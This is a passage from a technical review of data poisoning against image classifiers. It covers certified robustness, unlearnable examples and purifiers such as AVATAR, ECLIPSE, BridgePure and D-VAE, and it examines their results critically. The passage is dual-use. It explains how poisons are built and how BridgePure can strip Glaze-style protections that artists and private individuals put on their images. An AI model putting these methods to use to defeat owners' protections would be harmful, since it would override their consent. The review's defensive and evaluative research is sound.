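The certificate is also probably very loose, because it has to cover a worst-case training procedure that adds up the traces of the perturbation in all 500 poisons and changes its answer when the total is high enough. At σ = 0.25, the full 16/255 attack shifts that total by 311 standard deviations of the noise, so this procedure would always detect it. There is no evidence that ordinary training combines the traces nearly as efficiently.

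A more careful analysis of the votes cannot fix this, because Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the best possible from vote shares alone, and Weber and colleagues proved the same when the training set changes too. A tighter certificate would have to use facts about how networks learn or what the denoiser removes. Experiments with attacks can provide an upper bound on the norm that a model withstands. At σ = 0.1, 10,000 unanimous votes would certify a norm of 0.32, while the ℓ2 version of Gradient Matching beat more than half of the defended models with joint norms of up to roughly 80 to 145. The true limit for those models probably lies between these values.

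### Certificates since 2024

In June 2025, Hong and colleagues revised their paper under the title *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*. In the new abstract, they claim a certificate only for perturbations bounded in the ℓ2 norm, whereas they had originally claimed one for any p-norm. Work on smoothing with diffusion models has continued, but for test images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) guides the denoising according to the input and certifies the resulting prediction.

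*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a newer smoothing method that covers backdoors more fully. It certifies that the model's prediction stays the same when an attacker changes both the training set and the test image. The method uses tools from differential privacy to calculate how much protection each source of randomness provides, then combines these amounts into one guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers a limited number of added or removed training images plus a small change to the test image. The version for slightly perturbed training images, which is closer to clean-label poisoning, has results only for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

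Other researchers analyse the training process instead of treating it as an unknown function. Sosnin et al. (2025), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute a set containing all the weights training could reach under any allowed poisoning, then bound the worst behaviour within that set. *FullCert* (2024) gives guarantees that hold with certainty, not just with high probability, against small changes to every pixel. Such bounds can be loose. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to avoid this by solving for the worst case exactly, so that a failure to certify means a successful attack exists.

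Results on attacks that change labels suggest how much such knowledge of training can add. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* improves on votes between separately trained classifiers by using a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. On CIFAR-10, its method certifies up to 26.5% more label changes for the median test image while splitting the data into a hundredth as many parts. The certificate does not cover clean-label attacks, which change pixels instead of labels.

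## When every training image is perturbed

In a targeted attack or a backdoor, most training images are clean and the trained model looks normal. Indiscriminate poisoning leaves few clean images or none, and the trained model fails on ordinary test images. The poisoner may be a saboteur or, in the case of unlearnable examples, the owner of the images. A purifier works the same way whoever perturbed the images, so it can restore a sabotaged dataset but also strip the protection that artists and private individuals put on their pictures.

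### A shortcut to the label

The victim's training problem is the same as in a targeted attack, but the attacker now wants a high loss on ordinary images:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\,\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

The average runs over unperturbed images, and every training image may carry a perturbation of up to ε.

Most attacks achieve this by adding a pattern to each image that makes its class easier to predict than the image's content does. The network learns these patterns and learns little about what, for example, a horse looks like. Ordinary test images lack the patterns, so the network classifies them little better than chance.

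The EM attack (short for error-minimising) chooses the perturbations and the weights of a stand-in network together, so that both lower the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\,\theta),\,y)\Big]$$

Once the loss is close to zero, the gradients are too, and training stops improving the network. REM is a version of EM that also withstands adversarial training. LSP needs no optimisation. It adds random patches of colour that a linear classifier can sort by class, and can process a whole dataset in seconds. Another attack, One-Pixel Shortcut, changes a single pixel per image.

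Dolatabadi and colleagues tested such attacks on a ResNet-18, which reaches 94.5% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 11.5% under NTGA, an attack that requires no knowledge of the victim's network, and to 10.8% under LSP, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Under TAP it fell below chance, to 7.9%, probably because TAP gives each image features of a wrong class and the network learns to attach the wrong label to those features.

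Unlike the damage from a backdoor, this damage is easy to see, but only on unperturbed test images. A victim who tests on a held-out part of the perturbed dataset would probably see high accuracy, because the shortcut works there too.

The defender's main difficulty is the lack of a clean majority. Filters such as EPIC and SAGE work by detecting images that differ from the rest, and here there may be none. Traces of poison left after purification are also more dangerous when every image carries them. For example, the traces of the Narcissus trigger left by the EBM were harmless in 500 images but effective in 5,000. On the other hand, no trigger appears at test time, and accuracy after purification is enough to judge the defence because it reflects both the remaining poison and the damage to the images.

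Stopping training early does not solve the problem. Dolatabadi and colleagues recorded the best accuracy that undefended models reached at any point in training, which was 67% under TAP and between 22% and 39% under six other attacks.

### What plain diffusion recovers

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran AVATAR, their diffusion purifier from 2023, with 100 steps on four datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after purification. ImageNet-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes at a much higher resolution than the other datasets. The AR attack generates each pixel's noise from that of its neighbours.

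| Dataset | Clean data, no defence | NTGA | EM | TAP | REM | LSP | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 11.5 → 88.0 | 24.9 → 91.0 | 7.9 → 90.7 | 20.5 → 88.5 | 10.8 → 85.7 | 12.1 → 91.6 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 9.7 → 89.8 | 9.1 → 93.8 | 66.0 → 93.4 | 11.6 → 88.5 | 10.6 → 83.8 | 6.8 → 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0 | 1.3 → 64.0 | 2.1 → 65.7 | 14.1 → 65.0 | 10.9 → 64.9 | 1.4 → 58.5 | 2.2 → 64.5 |
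| ImageNet-100 | 80.1 | 74.7 → 71.1 | 1.8 → 72.8 | 9.1 → 76.5 | 13.3 → 39.8 | 43.5 → 59.9 | – |

On CIFAR-10, much of the remaining loss comes from the purifier rather than the poison. AVATAR's accuracy with no attack is 90.2%, and models trained on purified EM, TAP and AR images did slightly better. Only the results for NTGA, REM and LSP suggest that some poison survived. On ImageNet-100, purification lowered accuracy under NTGA, which had barely reduced it to begin with, and recovered at most half of the lost accuracy under REM and LSP.

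Simpler methods can match AVATAR on individual attacks. Turning every image grey gives 92.1% against EM, a point more than AVATAR, but only 9.6% against TAP. JPEG compression gives 69% to 85% across seven attacks, while AVATAR never falls below 85.7%. A defender who cannot tell which attack produced the perturbations needs that consistency.

Bhat and colleagues are the only group in this comparison to have tried an energy-based model (EBM), and they tested it only against NTGA. Accuracy was 85.2% with the EBM, 83.5% with their diffusion model and 79.2% with JPEG. They list AVATAR at 86.2%, a figure they copied from Dolatabadi and colleagues, but the later version of that group's paper gives 88.0%. AVATAR also had an advantage because it used a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10, while Bhat and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 purifiers on other images. With a diffusion model trained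 on ImageNet, AVATAR's accuracy against NTGA was 86.4%. The EBM is therefore about a point behind AVATAR under fairer conditions, but one attack is too little evidence to rank them.

### Guiding the denoiser

The more noise a purifier adds, the more of the picture the denoiser has to invent. Jiang and colleagues tried to limit this in 2023 with joint-conditional diffusion, which steers each denoising step towards the protected image. Let x̃_t be the protected image with noise added to level t, and μ_θ the usual denoised mean. The reverse step becomes

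$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)-\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\big[\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{pixel}}(x_t,\tilde{x}_t)+\lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{percept}}(x_t,\tilde{x}_t)\big]+\sigma_t z$$

D_pixel is the mean squared error, D_percept compares the two images' features in a separate network, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the guidance. Jiang and colleagues reason that the perturbation is small and invisible, so an image that stays close to the protected version also stays close to the clean one.

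On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy is 93.1% against EM, 92.2% against REM, 92.4% against LSP and 90.8% against TAP, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on clean data. The largest gain over AVATAR is 6.7 points, against LSP. The method also works when the victim trains without labels. With SimCLR, which learns features by comparing altered copies of the same image, purification raised accuracy from 44.9% to 86.6%, compared with 90.4% on clean data.

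The guidance accounts for only part of the improvement. In an ablation on EM, accuracy was 90.6% with a diffusion model trained from scratch and no guidance. Starting from a model already trained on other images raised it to 91.9%, and adding the guidance raised it to 93.1%. No such breakdown exists for LSP, where the gain over AVATAR was largest.

These results are probably inflated, because Jiang and colleagues trained the diffusion model on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, without labels, and then tested the classifier on the same images. The purifier may have added details of the test images to the training set. The effect cannot be large for EM, because a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 still gave 92.1%. For LSP, that model gave 89.1%, so about half of the advantage over AVATAR disappeared.

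Steering towards the protected image can also preserve the protection. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested both purifiers against One-Pixel Shortcut on CIFAR-10. AVATAR reached 87.9%, but joint-conditional diffusion only 58.6%. Leaving the single altered pixel in place adds little to either distance, and restoring its original colour would move the image away from the protected version.

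### Smooth perturbations and the ECLIPSE remedy

Greyscale conversion defeats EM but not TAP because the two attacks leave different kinds of pattern. EM, REM and LSP produce low-frequency patterns that spread smoothly over large areas and consist mostly of colour. TAP and AR produce high-frequency patterns that change from pixel to pixel. ECLIPSE, the purifier that Xianlong Wang and colleagues trained on 2,000 clean images, deals with the two kinds separately.

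After the diffusion step, ECLIPSE converts each image to greyscale with 40% probability, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every image. Random greyscale makes colour patterns unreliable as a shortcut, because the network has to recognise the grey images by their content. It still sees colour in the other images, as it will in the test images. The light noise is meant to counter SEP, whose fine-grained perturbations partly survive the diffusion step.

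The ablation shows what each step contributes. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. URP adds the same random noise to every image in a class, and EFP is an attack designed to defeat adversarial training.

| Steps applied | EM | REM | LSP | SEP | TAP | URP | AR | EFP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 27.3 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 26.2 | 16.8 | 10.6 | 86.6 | 27.3 |
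| Diffusion | 27.5 | 35.7 | 39.9 | 45.0 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 60.2 |
| Diffusion, greyscale | 73.2 | 67.5 | 81.6 | 41.3 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 77.6 | 74.7 |
| Diffusion, noise | 61.3 | 77.3 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| Greyscale, noise | 78.8 | 75.5 | 80.1 | 14.7 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 61.0 | 81.6 | 70.5 |
| All three | 82.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 77.2 | 83.8 |

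Diffusion alone counters TAP, URP and AR almost completely but leaves accuracy below 50% under EM, REM, LSP and SEP. The three steps together raise accuracy above 77% under every attack. Xianlong Wang and colleagues conclude that diffusion removes fine-grained perturbations but leaves smooth ones, which greyscale conversion then removes.

The results only loosely fit this explanation. Against REM, a smooth attack, light noise helped more than greyscale did. Under EFP, the full method lowered accuracy by more than nine points, because EFP does little harm to a normally trained network. A defender who purifies as a precaution would lose that accuracy without knowing it.

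The weakness against smooth patterns also comes largely from this particular diffusion model. Yihan Wang and colleagues, the BridgePure group, ran AVATAR with a fully trained model and obtained 88.5% against EM, 89.7% against REM and 89.1% against LSP. The ECLIPSE paper lists 27.5%, 35.7% and 39.9% for AVATAR, but these figures duplicate that paper's own diffusion-only row and do not come from AVATAR as published.

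Smooth patterns seem somewhat harder to remove even with a well-trained model. In AVATAR's own results, accuracy after purification was lowest against LSP on all three datasets of small images, and against REM and LSP on ImageNet-100. But the gap on CIFAR-10 is a few points rather than fifty. ECLIPSE's extra steps are most useful to a defender who has very little clean data.

With no attack, ECLIPSE reaches 90.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.0% for an undefended ResNet-18. AVATAR lowers accuracy by almost the same amount, and JPEG compression lowers it further, to 85.2%. Across nine attacks, including one tailored to ECLIPSE, JPEG averages about four points lower than ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE's advantage disappears on ImageNet, where Xianlong Wang and colleagues tested three fine-grained attacks with a ResNet-18. ECLIPSE reached 61.9%, 60.4% and 58.9%, and JPEG reached 61.2%, 60.8% and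 59.4%.

They also acknowledge that ECLIPSE is less effective against perturbations with no size limit, such as attacks that apply a slight blur-like filter to each image, with a different filter for each class.

### Learning to undo a protection from examples

AVATAR, joint-conditional diffusion and ECLIPSE work without information about what the perturbation looks like, but BridgePure relies on examples of it. Tools that protect images are often available to anyone. Glaze, for instance, is a free program that alters paintings so that image generators cannot learn the artist's style from them. Such a tool cannot check who owns the pictures, so someone who finds a few unprotected images of the same kind can run them through it to get pairs of images before and after protection.

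Yihan Wang and colleagues use these pairs to train a diffusion bridge. An ordinary diffusion process runs from an image x₀ to pure noise. A bridge runs from the unprotected image x₀ to its protected version x_T, with noise only in between. The network s_θ always sees the protected image as well as the current one, and it learns the score of the bridge:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\lVert s_\theta(x_t,x_T,t)-\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t\,|\,x_0,x_T)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

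Here λ(t) weights the noise levels, and q describes the images that the bridge passes through between its two ends. To remove a protection, the attacker starts from a protected image and follows the bridge backwards. For some attacks, adding a little noise to the protected images first helps by keeping the network from memorising a small set of pairs.

The next table compares accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, where a model trained on clean images reaches 94.0%. All the figures come from Yihan Wang and colleagues' own runs.

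| Protection | None removed | AVATAR | Joint-conditional | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 23.8 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| LSP | 13.9 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| NTGA | 12.9 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 13.7 | 87.9 | 58.6 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| REM | 21.0 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 93.5 |
| TAP | 9.5 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 92.9 |

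With 4,000 pairs, BridgePure comes within about a point of clean training in every case. With 500 pairs, it does so for the first four protections but is worse than AVATAR against REM and TAP. These are best-case figures, since Yihan Wang and colleagues report the best of four settings for each attack. An attacker would need some clean labelled images to pick the best setting.

Other purifiers disturb and redraw the whole image, so they lose several points even when they remove all the poison. BridgePure learns what the protection added and can leave the rest alone. Its outputs resemble the originals more closely than the protected images do, while the other purifiers' outputs resemble them less closely.

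The method also works on faces. In a test with photographs of 100 people, recognition accuracy was 88% without any protection and between 2% and 3% under three protections. With 500 pairs, the method raised accuracy on the protected photographs to between 82% and 88%.

With an artist's consent, Yihan Wang and colleagues protected 20 of his paintings with Glaze and a similar tool called Mist. They trained bridges on only 5 or 10 of his other pictures, purified the 20 paintings, and adapted Stable Diffusion to the purified versions. When the model was adapted to the protected paintings, irregular patterns or blocks filled the images it generated. These disappeared after purification. The evidence consists of example pictures in one artist's style, so it does not show how often the method succeeds.

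BridgePure is less useful for repairing a sabotaged dataset, because the victim needs access to the attack to make pairs, and a saboteur has no reason to provide that access. But when an owner protects images with a public tool, anyone can use that tool to make pairs. This makes BridgePure, which restores the most accuracy of the purifiers described here, also the one best suited to removing owners' protections.

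### Whether to remove owners' protections

*DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) gives the owners' reasons for perturbing their photographs. Companies collect personal photographs from social media without consent and use them for purposes such as facial recognition. Privacy law mostly governs how data is collected and managed, and owners have few ways to prevent the use of pictures that are already in a training set. A perturbation that makes the pictures useless for training is one of the few measures owners can take themselves.

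The argument for purification is that indiscriminate poisoning can also be used as an attack. Xianlong Wang and colleagues point to firms that scrape training images from untrusted sources and may use the resulting models where safety matters. A purifier cannot determine from an image why it was perturbed. To remove malicious perturbations but leave those that owners add to prevent unauthorized training, it would need outside information, such as a record of who owns each image and what they permit.

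Several groups present their purifiers as warnings. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that protection is inherently weak because owners cannot update a photograph they have already shared when someone invents a new countermeasure. Jiang and colleagues add that owners can perturb only their own images, and that a scraper can learn from similar unprotected ones. On this view, publishing a purifier warns people not to rely on a protection that would fail anyway. It also gives scrapers a working method and, for both AVATAR and joint-conditional diffusion, public code. As a remedy, Yihan Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services verify that users own the images they submit.

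Bhat and colleagues chose to limit their tests to the single NTGA experiment for two reasons. Indiscriminate poisoning leaves no hidden weakness in a deployed model, so they consider it a much smaller risk than backdoors. They also accept that it has ethical uses, such as protecting artists whose work companies use without permission while the law is unsettled, and they were unsure whether further research would do more good than harm. Their restraint has limited practical effect because they released the code for their purifiers, and the one experiment already shows that the EBM undoes most of NTGA's damage.

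The same conflict exists for protections against image generators and editing tools. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that purification makes protected pictures editable again. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses LightShed, a system trained to detect the perturbations added by Glaze and a related tool, Nightshade, and to reconstruct them so they can be removed. Owners still have some protection when collections are very large. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) notes that generative purifiers restore data well but need complex models and extra data, which makes them hard to apply at that scale.

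### Protections designed to survive purification

Newer protections avoid the fine-grained noise that purifiers remove most easily. *BlurGuard* (2025) protects pictures against AI editing with perturbations that contain very little high-frequency detail. In its tests, purification easily defeated all the earlier protections, but BlurGuard withstood all seven purification methods. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) perturbs the compressed representation from which a generator rebuilds the image, and reports that this resists diffusion purification better than earlier protections did.

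ECLIPSE's lead author, Xianlong Wang, has also worked on protections that can withstand it. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine ordinary pixel noise with a colour shift. They add one constant to the red channel of every image in a class, another to the green and a third to the blue. They report that the combination withstood seven defences better than 12 earlier schemes did.

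Noise does not hide such a shift, because the noise mostly averages out over a channel's pixels. After 100 steps on the linear schedule, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. A CIFAR-10 channel has 1,024 pixels, so the noise in the channel's average is 32 times smaller, or about 0.01. A constant shift of 8/255 is still about 0.06 on this scale, six times as large. The denoiser is also unlikely to correct the shift, because ordinary photographs differ in brightness and tint by much more than that.

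Meerza and colleagues go further and change the picture's content. They encode each image as a list of 512 numbers that describe its overall appearance, adjust those numbers until a stand-in network has almost nothing left to learn, and decode the result. The changes look like different lighting or a slightly different tone, and the owner can choose a specific change, such as adding a smile. A purifier that makes images more natural has little to remove from a picture that already looks natural. But the owner has to publish an altered picture, and a bridge trained on before-and-after pairs might still learn to reverse the change.

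All of these protections also depend on how much of the training set they cover. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, point out that ordinary unlearnable examples lose their effect when a model also trains on clean images, as it usually would in practice. They propose perturbations that increase the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the data, and report that these still work when mixed with clean images. Someone who owns a few photographs in a scraped collection of millions would face such a mixture, but most of the tests of protections and purifiers described here perturbed the entire training set.

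## Computing cost and purifiers that need only one pass

An EBM or diffusion purifier runs a neural network on every training image dozens of times. Bhat and colleagues timed this for CIFAR-10 on a TPU v3, a Google chip for machine learning. Training one classifier without a defence took 3,690 seconds. Purifying the dataset took another 923 seconds with 150 Langevin steps, or 4,181 seconds with 75 diffusion steps.

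A diffusion step therefore took about nine times as much computation as a Langevin step, even though a Langevin step also computes a gradient. The diffusion network is probably much larger. In the design of Ho and colleagues, each step runs a complete U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again.

### The cost per model

If n models share one purified dataset, the cost per model is

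$$C=C_{\mathrm{train}}+\frac{C_{\mathrm{purify}}}{n}$$

The table gives Bhat and colleagues' figures in seconds per model.

| Defence | One model | Ten models (Narcissus) | 100 models (Gradient Matching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or JPEG | 3,690 | 5,288 | 3,673 |
| EPIC | 3,650 | 5,212 | 3,624 |
| FrieNDs | 11,502 | 12,868 | 11,578 |
| EBM | 4,613 | 5,380 | 3,699 |
| Diffusion | 7,871 | 5,706 | 3,731 |

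Purifying the data with the EBM adds 25% to the time it takes to train one model, and purifying it with diffusion adds 113%. If a company trains 100 models on the same purified images, these increases fall to about 0.3% and 1.1%. They don't fall this way for the benchmark's 100 Gradient Matching attacks, because each attack has its own poisoned dataset.

FrieNDs triples the training time, and Bhat and colleagues assume that the defender spends this extra time on every model, which may be too pessimistic. FrieNDs computes each image's perturbation only once, after a few passes of training, and *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* reports that perturbations computed with one architecture also protect others, so a defender could reuse them. Adding the random noise should take little time. If the fixed perturbations account for nearly all of the extra time, sharing them among 100 models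 would bring the average training time, including the perturbations, below 3,800 seconds per model. The published timings do not separate the time spent on the perturbations from the time spent on the random noise.

JPEG adds no measurable time, which strengthens the case for it against small perturbations on CIFAR-10.

### What the timings leave out

The table does not include training the purifier. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that this takes substantial computation and data but give no figure. A rough estimate is possible from their algorithm for training the EBM, which makes 150,000 updates and runs 100 Langevin steps on a batch of images per update. Assuming batches of 100 images, that is 1.5 billion steps on single images, 200 times as many as purifying CIFAR-10 requires. At the measured speed, training would take about 51 hours, as long as training 50 classifiers.

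A defender can train one purifier and use it on many datasets, because a purifier trained on other images still works. Downloading a trained model avoids the training but requires trusting its maker.

The combined purifiers for stronger attacks have no published timings either. Scaling the measured times by the number of steps gives about 5,100 seconds for the EBM followed by diffusion, and about 14,200 seconds (four hours) for alternating rounds. Selective purification would take about 3,500 seconds, less than diffusion alone, because it purifies only half of the images.

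### An estimate for larger datasets

Purification time should be proportional to the number of images and the number of steps. For a convolutional network of fixed design, it should also be roughly proportional to the number of pixels per image. The next table applies these rules to the CIFAR-10 timings. Only the first row contains measurements, and all figures are for the same hardware.

| Dataset | Images | Width and height | EBM, 150 steps | Diffusion, 75 steps |
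|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 32 | 15 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 64 | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 224 | 13 days | 61 days |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 224 | 11 years | 52 years |

A defender can split the work among many machines, since each image is purified separately. But the estimates are probably too low for large images, which may need a bigger network and more steps. A perturbation of a given strength per pixel is also easier to detect in a larger image, because the noise averages out over more pixels.

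Purification may also require more compute relative to training. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trains on each image 200 times, so running a small purifier 150 times per image adds only a quarter to the total compute. A large model may train on each image from the web only a few times. Purification could then take more compute than training unless the model is much larger than the purifier.

Training the purifier is also harder at ImageNet scale. *EBM Life Cycle* (2022) extended test-time purification with EBMs to ImageNet and stated that realistic use requires more efficient training.

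Keeping only a diffusion model's first prediction would cut the time to purify CIFAR-10 to about 56 seconds at the measured speed, but that prediction is blurry, which probably lowers accuracy. Two other purifiers avoid the chain of steps by compressing each image into a short code.

### Why a narrow code should drop a perturbation

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. If the code is too small to hold every detail, the autoencoder learns to keep the details that reduce the reconstruction error most. Storing a perturbation of 8/255 reduces the error very little because the perturbation is so small.

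Information theory makes this precise for the one-dimensional example used for the other purifiers. Suppose again that natural images vary along some direction with variance s², and that the code allows a squared error of D. The most economical code spends nothing on directions where s² is below D. In the others, it retains this share of any perturbation:

$$1-\frac{D}{s^2}$$

With D at 0.0063 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the code retains nothing where natural images have a standard deviation of 0.05, 90% where it is 0.25, and 99% where it is 1. For 75 diffusion steps, the shares were 4%, 49% and 94%. A narrow code can therefore erase rare patterns completely, but if a perturbation resembles ordinary image content, the code may preserve more of it than diffusion does.

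### D-VAE

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, developed a purifier called D-VAE for datasets in which every image may carry a perturbation. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random draw z from that distribution. The closer these distributions are to a standard normal, the less the code reveals about the image. D-VAE minimises

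$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lVert(x-\hat{x})-\hat{p}\rVert^2+\lambda\max\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)),\,k\big)$$

where x̂ is the rebuilt image and k sets how much information the code may carry. A second decoder produces p̂, an estimate of the perturbation, from the code and a learned list of numbers for the image's class. It learns from x − x̂, the part of the image that the first decoder failed to rebuild.

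Yi Yu and colleagues also argue that the constraint works best against strong shortcuts. Let r be half the distance between two classes along some feature, divided by the spread within each class. A strong shortcut has a high r. They prove that, after rescaling, the feature's divergence from a normal distribution lies between ½ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ln(1 + r²). A tight limit on this divergence therefore prevents a strong shortcut from passing through the code intact. But the same applies to a natural feature that separates the classes equally well, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why the picture survives. It also doesn't cover Gradient Matching, whose poisons don't work by separating the classes.

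Purification takes two stages:

1. Train D-VAE on the suspect images with a very narrow code (k = 1 for CIFAR-10), and subtract the estimated perturbation from each image.
2. Train a new D-VAE on the result with a wider code (k = 3), subtract its estimate, then run the images through once more and keep the rebuilt versions.

Each image thus goes through a network three times rather than once, but this still avoids a long chain of steps. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, the two training runs took 23 minutes and the three passes took less than two minutes. Training the classifier took 16 minutes. These timings include training the purifier, unlike those of Bhat and colleagues. However, the defender has to repeat that training for every new dataset, because D-VAE learns the perturbation from the images it cleans.

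Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 84.7% for the diffusion purifier AVATAR and 82.6% for JPEG. With no attack, accuracy was 93.3%, 1.3 points below an undefended model. The lead over AVATAR may be partly due to how AVATAR was implemented, since it reached 71.6% against One-Pixel Shortcut in this comparison but 87.9% in tests by Yihan Wang and colleagues.

The narrow code alone does not remove every pattern. When Yi Yu and colleagues omitted the first stage, accuracy stayed near 91% against EM, TAP, SEP and AR but fell to 67% against the smooth patches of LSP and to 52% against One-Pixel Shortcut. Both attacks give every image in a class the same pattern, which is easy to encode but also easy to estimate and subtract.

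Yi Yu and colleagues tested D-VAE only on unlearnable examples, and at least 20% of the images in their mixed datasets were perturbed. D-VAE's performance against targeted attacks and backdoors that alter 1% of the data is unknown.

### PureVQ-GAN

In September 2025, Branch and colleagues proposed PureVQ-GAN to defend against those attacks. Its encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8-by-8 grid of feature lists. The purifier replaces each list with the nearest of 512 learned codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. If a perturbation is too weak to change which code is chosen at any of the 64 grid positions, the output is the same as for the clean image.

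Squared error alone would produce blurry images, so training also uses a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones. The decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Without the discriminator, protection remained strong but accuracy fell.

With a ResNet-18, no Gradient Matching or Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded, and the model's accuracy was 92.8% and 91.4% respectively. Narcissus succeeded 1.64% of the time. Accuracy under Narcissus was 94.6%, compared with 94.9% for the undefended model, so purification appears to barely reduce accuracy. Branch and colleagues state that their method is over 50 times faster than purifiers that need many steps.

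### Examining the comparison

The speed claim comes without measured times. A purifier 50 times faster than Bhat and colleagues' EBM would purify CIFAR-10 in 18 seconds, the time of three Langevin steps. The main model has 300 million parameters and may not be that fast. Branch and colleagues also recommend purifying every batch during classifier training. Over 200 passes through the data, even 18 seconds per pass would add an hour, which is how long the training itself takes. The defender could avoid this by storing the cleaned images after one pass.

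The protection results are not directly comparable either, because Branch and colleagues also recommend purifying test images, which Bhat and colleagues left alone. Purification could remove the Narcissus trigger before the image reaches the classifier, in which case the attack's low success rate would not show that the classifier is free of the backdoor. Purifying test images would also help accuracy, since the classifier would train and test on the same kind of image, but it adds computation to every query. Testing the same classifiers on raw images would show how much of the protection comes from the cleaned training set.

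The purifiers also learned from different data. Branch and colleagues trained theirs on the poisoned CIFAR-10 set and write that this matches the earlier protocol, but Bhat and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 purifiers learned from separate images derived from ImageNet. Training on the poisoned set exposes the purifier to the poisons, but 99% of the images are clean, and learning from the same images it will later rebuild should help accuracy.

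It is hard to explain why the reported accuracy is 1.8 points higher under Narcissus than under Gradient Matching, since each attack alters only 1% of the images. The two accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points for the EBM, the diffusion model and the undefended classifier.

Branch and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how closely two images match, of over 40 decibels. That seems high, because their purifier encodes each 3,072-byte image as 64 choices among 512 codes, which hold only 72 bytes of information. In Yi Yu and colleagues' tests, JPEG at quality 70 reached 28 decibels on CIFAR-10. A decoder could do much better from so small a code if it had memorised the training images, and this one has about twice as many parameters as the training set has colour values. But it might then have memorised the poisons too.

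It is also unclear which images the measurement compares. An image with a full 8/255 perturbation matches its clean original to about 30 decibels. If the output matched the poisoned input to 40 decibels, at least two-thirds of the perturbation would remain.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can control which codes are selected by encoders similar to the one in Branch and colleagues' purifier. Branch and colleagues argue that perturbations cannot do this precisely, and describe the code as a barrier that attackers "cannot bypass". But where an encoder's output lies near the boundary between two codes, a small change to the image can switch the code. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, perturbations of 4/255 cut the accuracy of two systems built on such codes from 94% and 99% to zero. The attackers could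 also push an image's codes close enough to those of a chosen image to make a language model describe the chosen one.

These attacks target finished systems rather than training, so they do not prove that PureVQ-GAN would fail. Bhagwatkar and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the encoder to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images, a step that PureVQ-GAN's training lacks. With this training, the second system kept 75% accuracy at 4/255 with no loss on clean images.

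## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Nearly all the poisons tested so far were designed for victims who train on the images unaltered. Bhat and colleagues used ready-made poisons or standard recipes, so none of their attackers expected a purifier. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can produce very different results. Gradient Matching, for instance, regained most of its success against random cropping and flipping once the attacker planned for them.

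As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an adaptive attack on PureGen, Bhat and colleagues' purifiers. Evidence of what such an attack might achieve is indirect and comes from test-time purification, one adaptive test of ECLIPSE, and image protections designed to survive purification.

### What an adaptive poisoner has to solve

The attacker's aim stays the same, but the victim now trains on purified images:

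$$\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(\Psi_{\xi_i}(x_i+\delta_i);\,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

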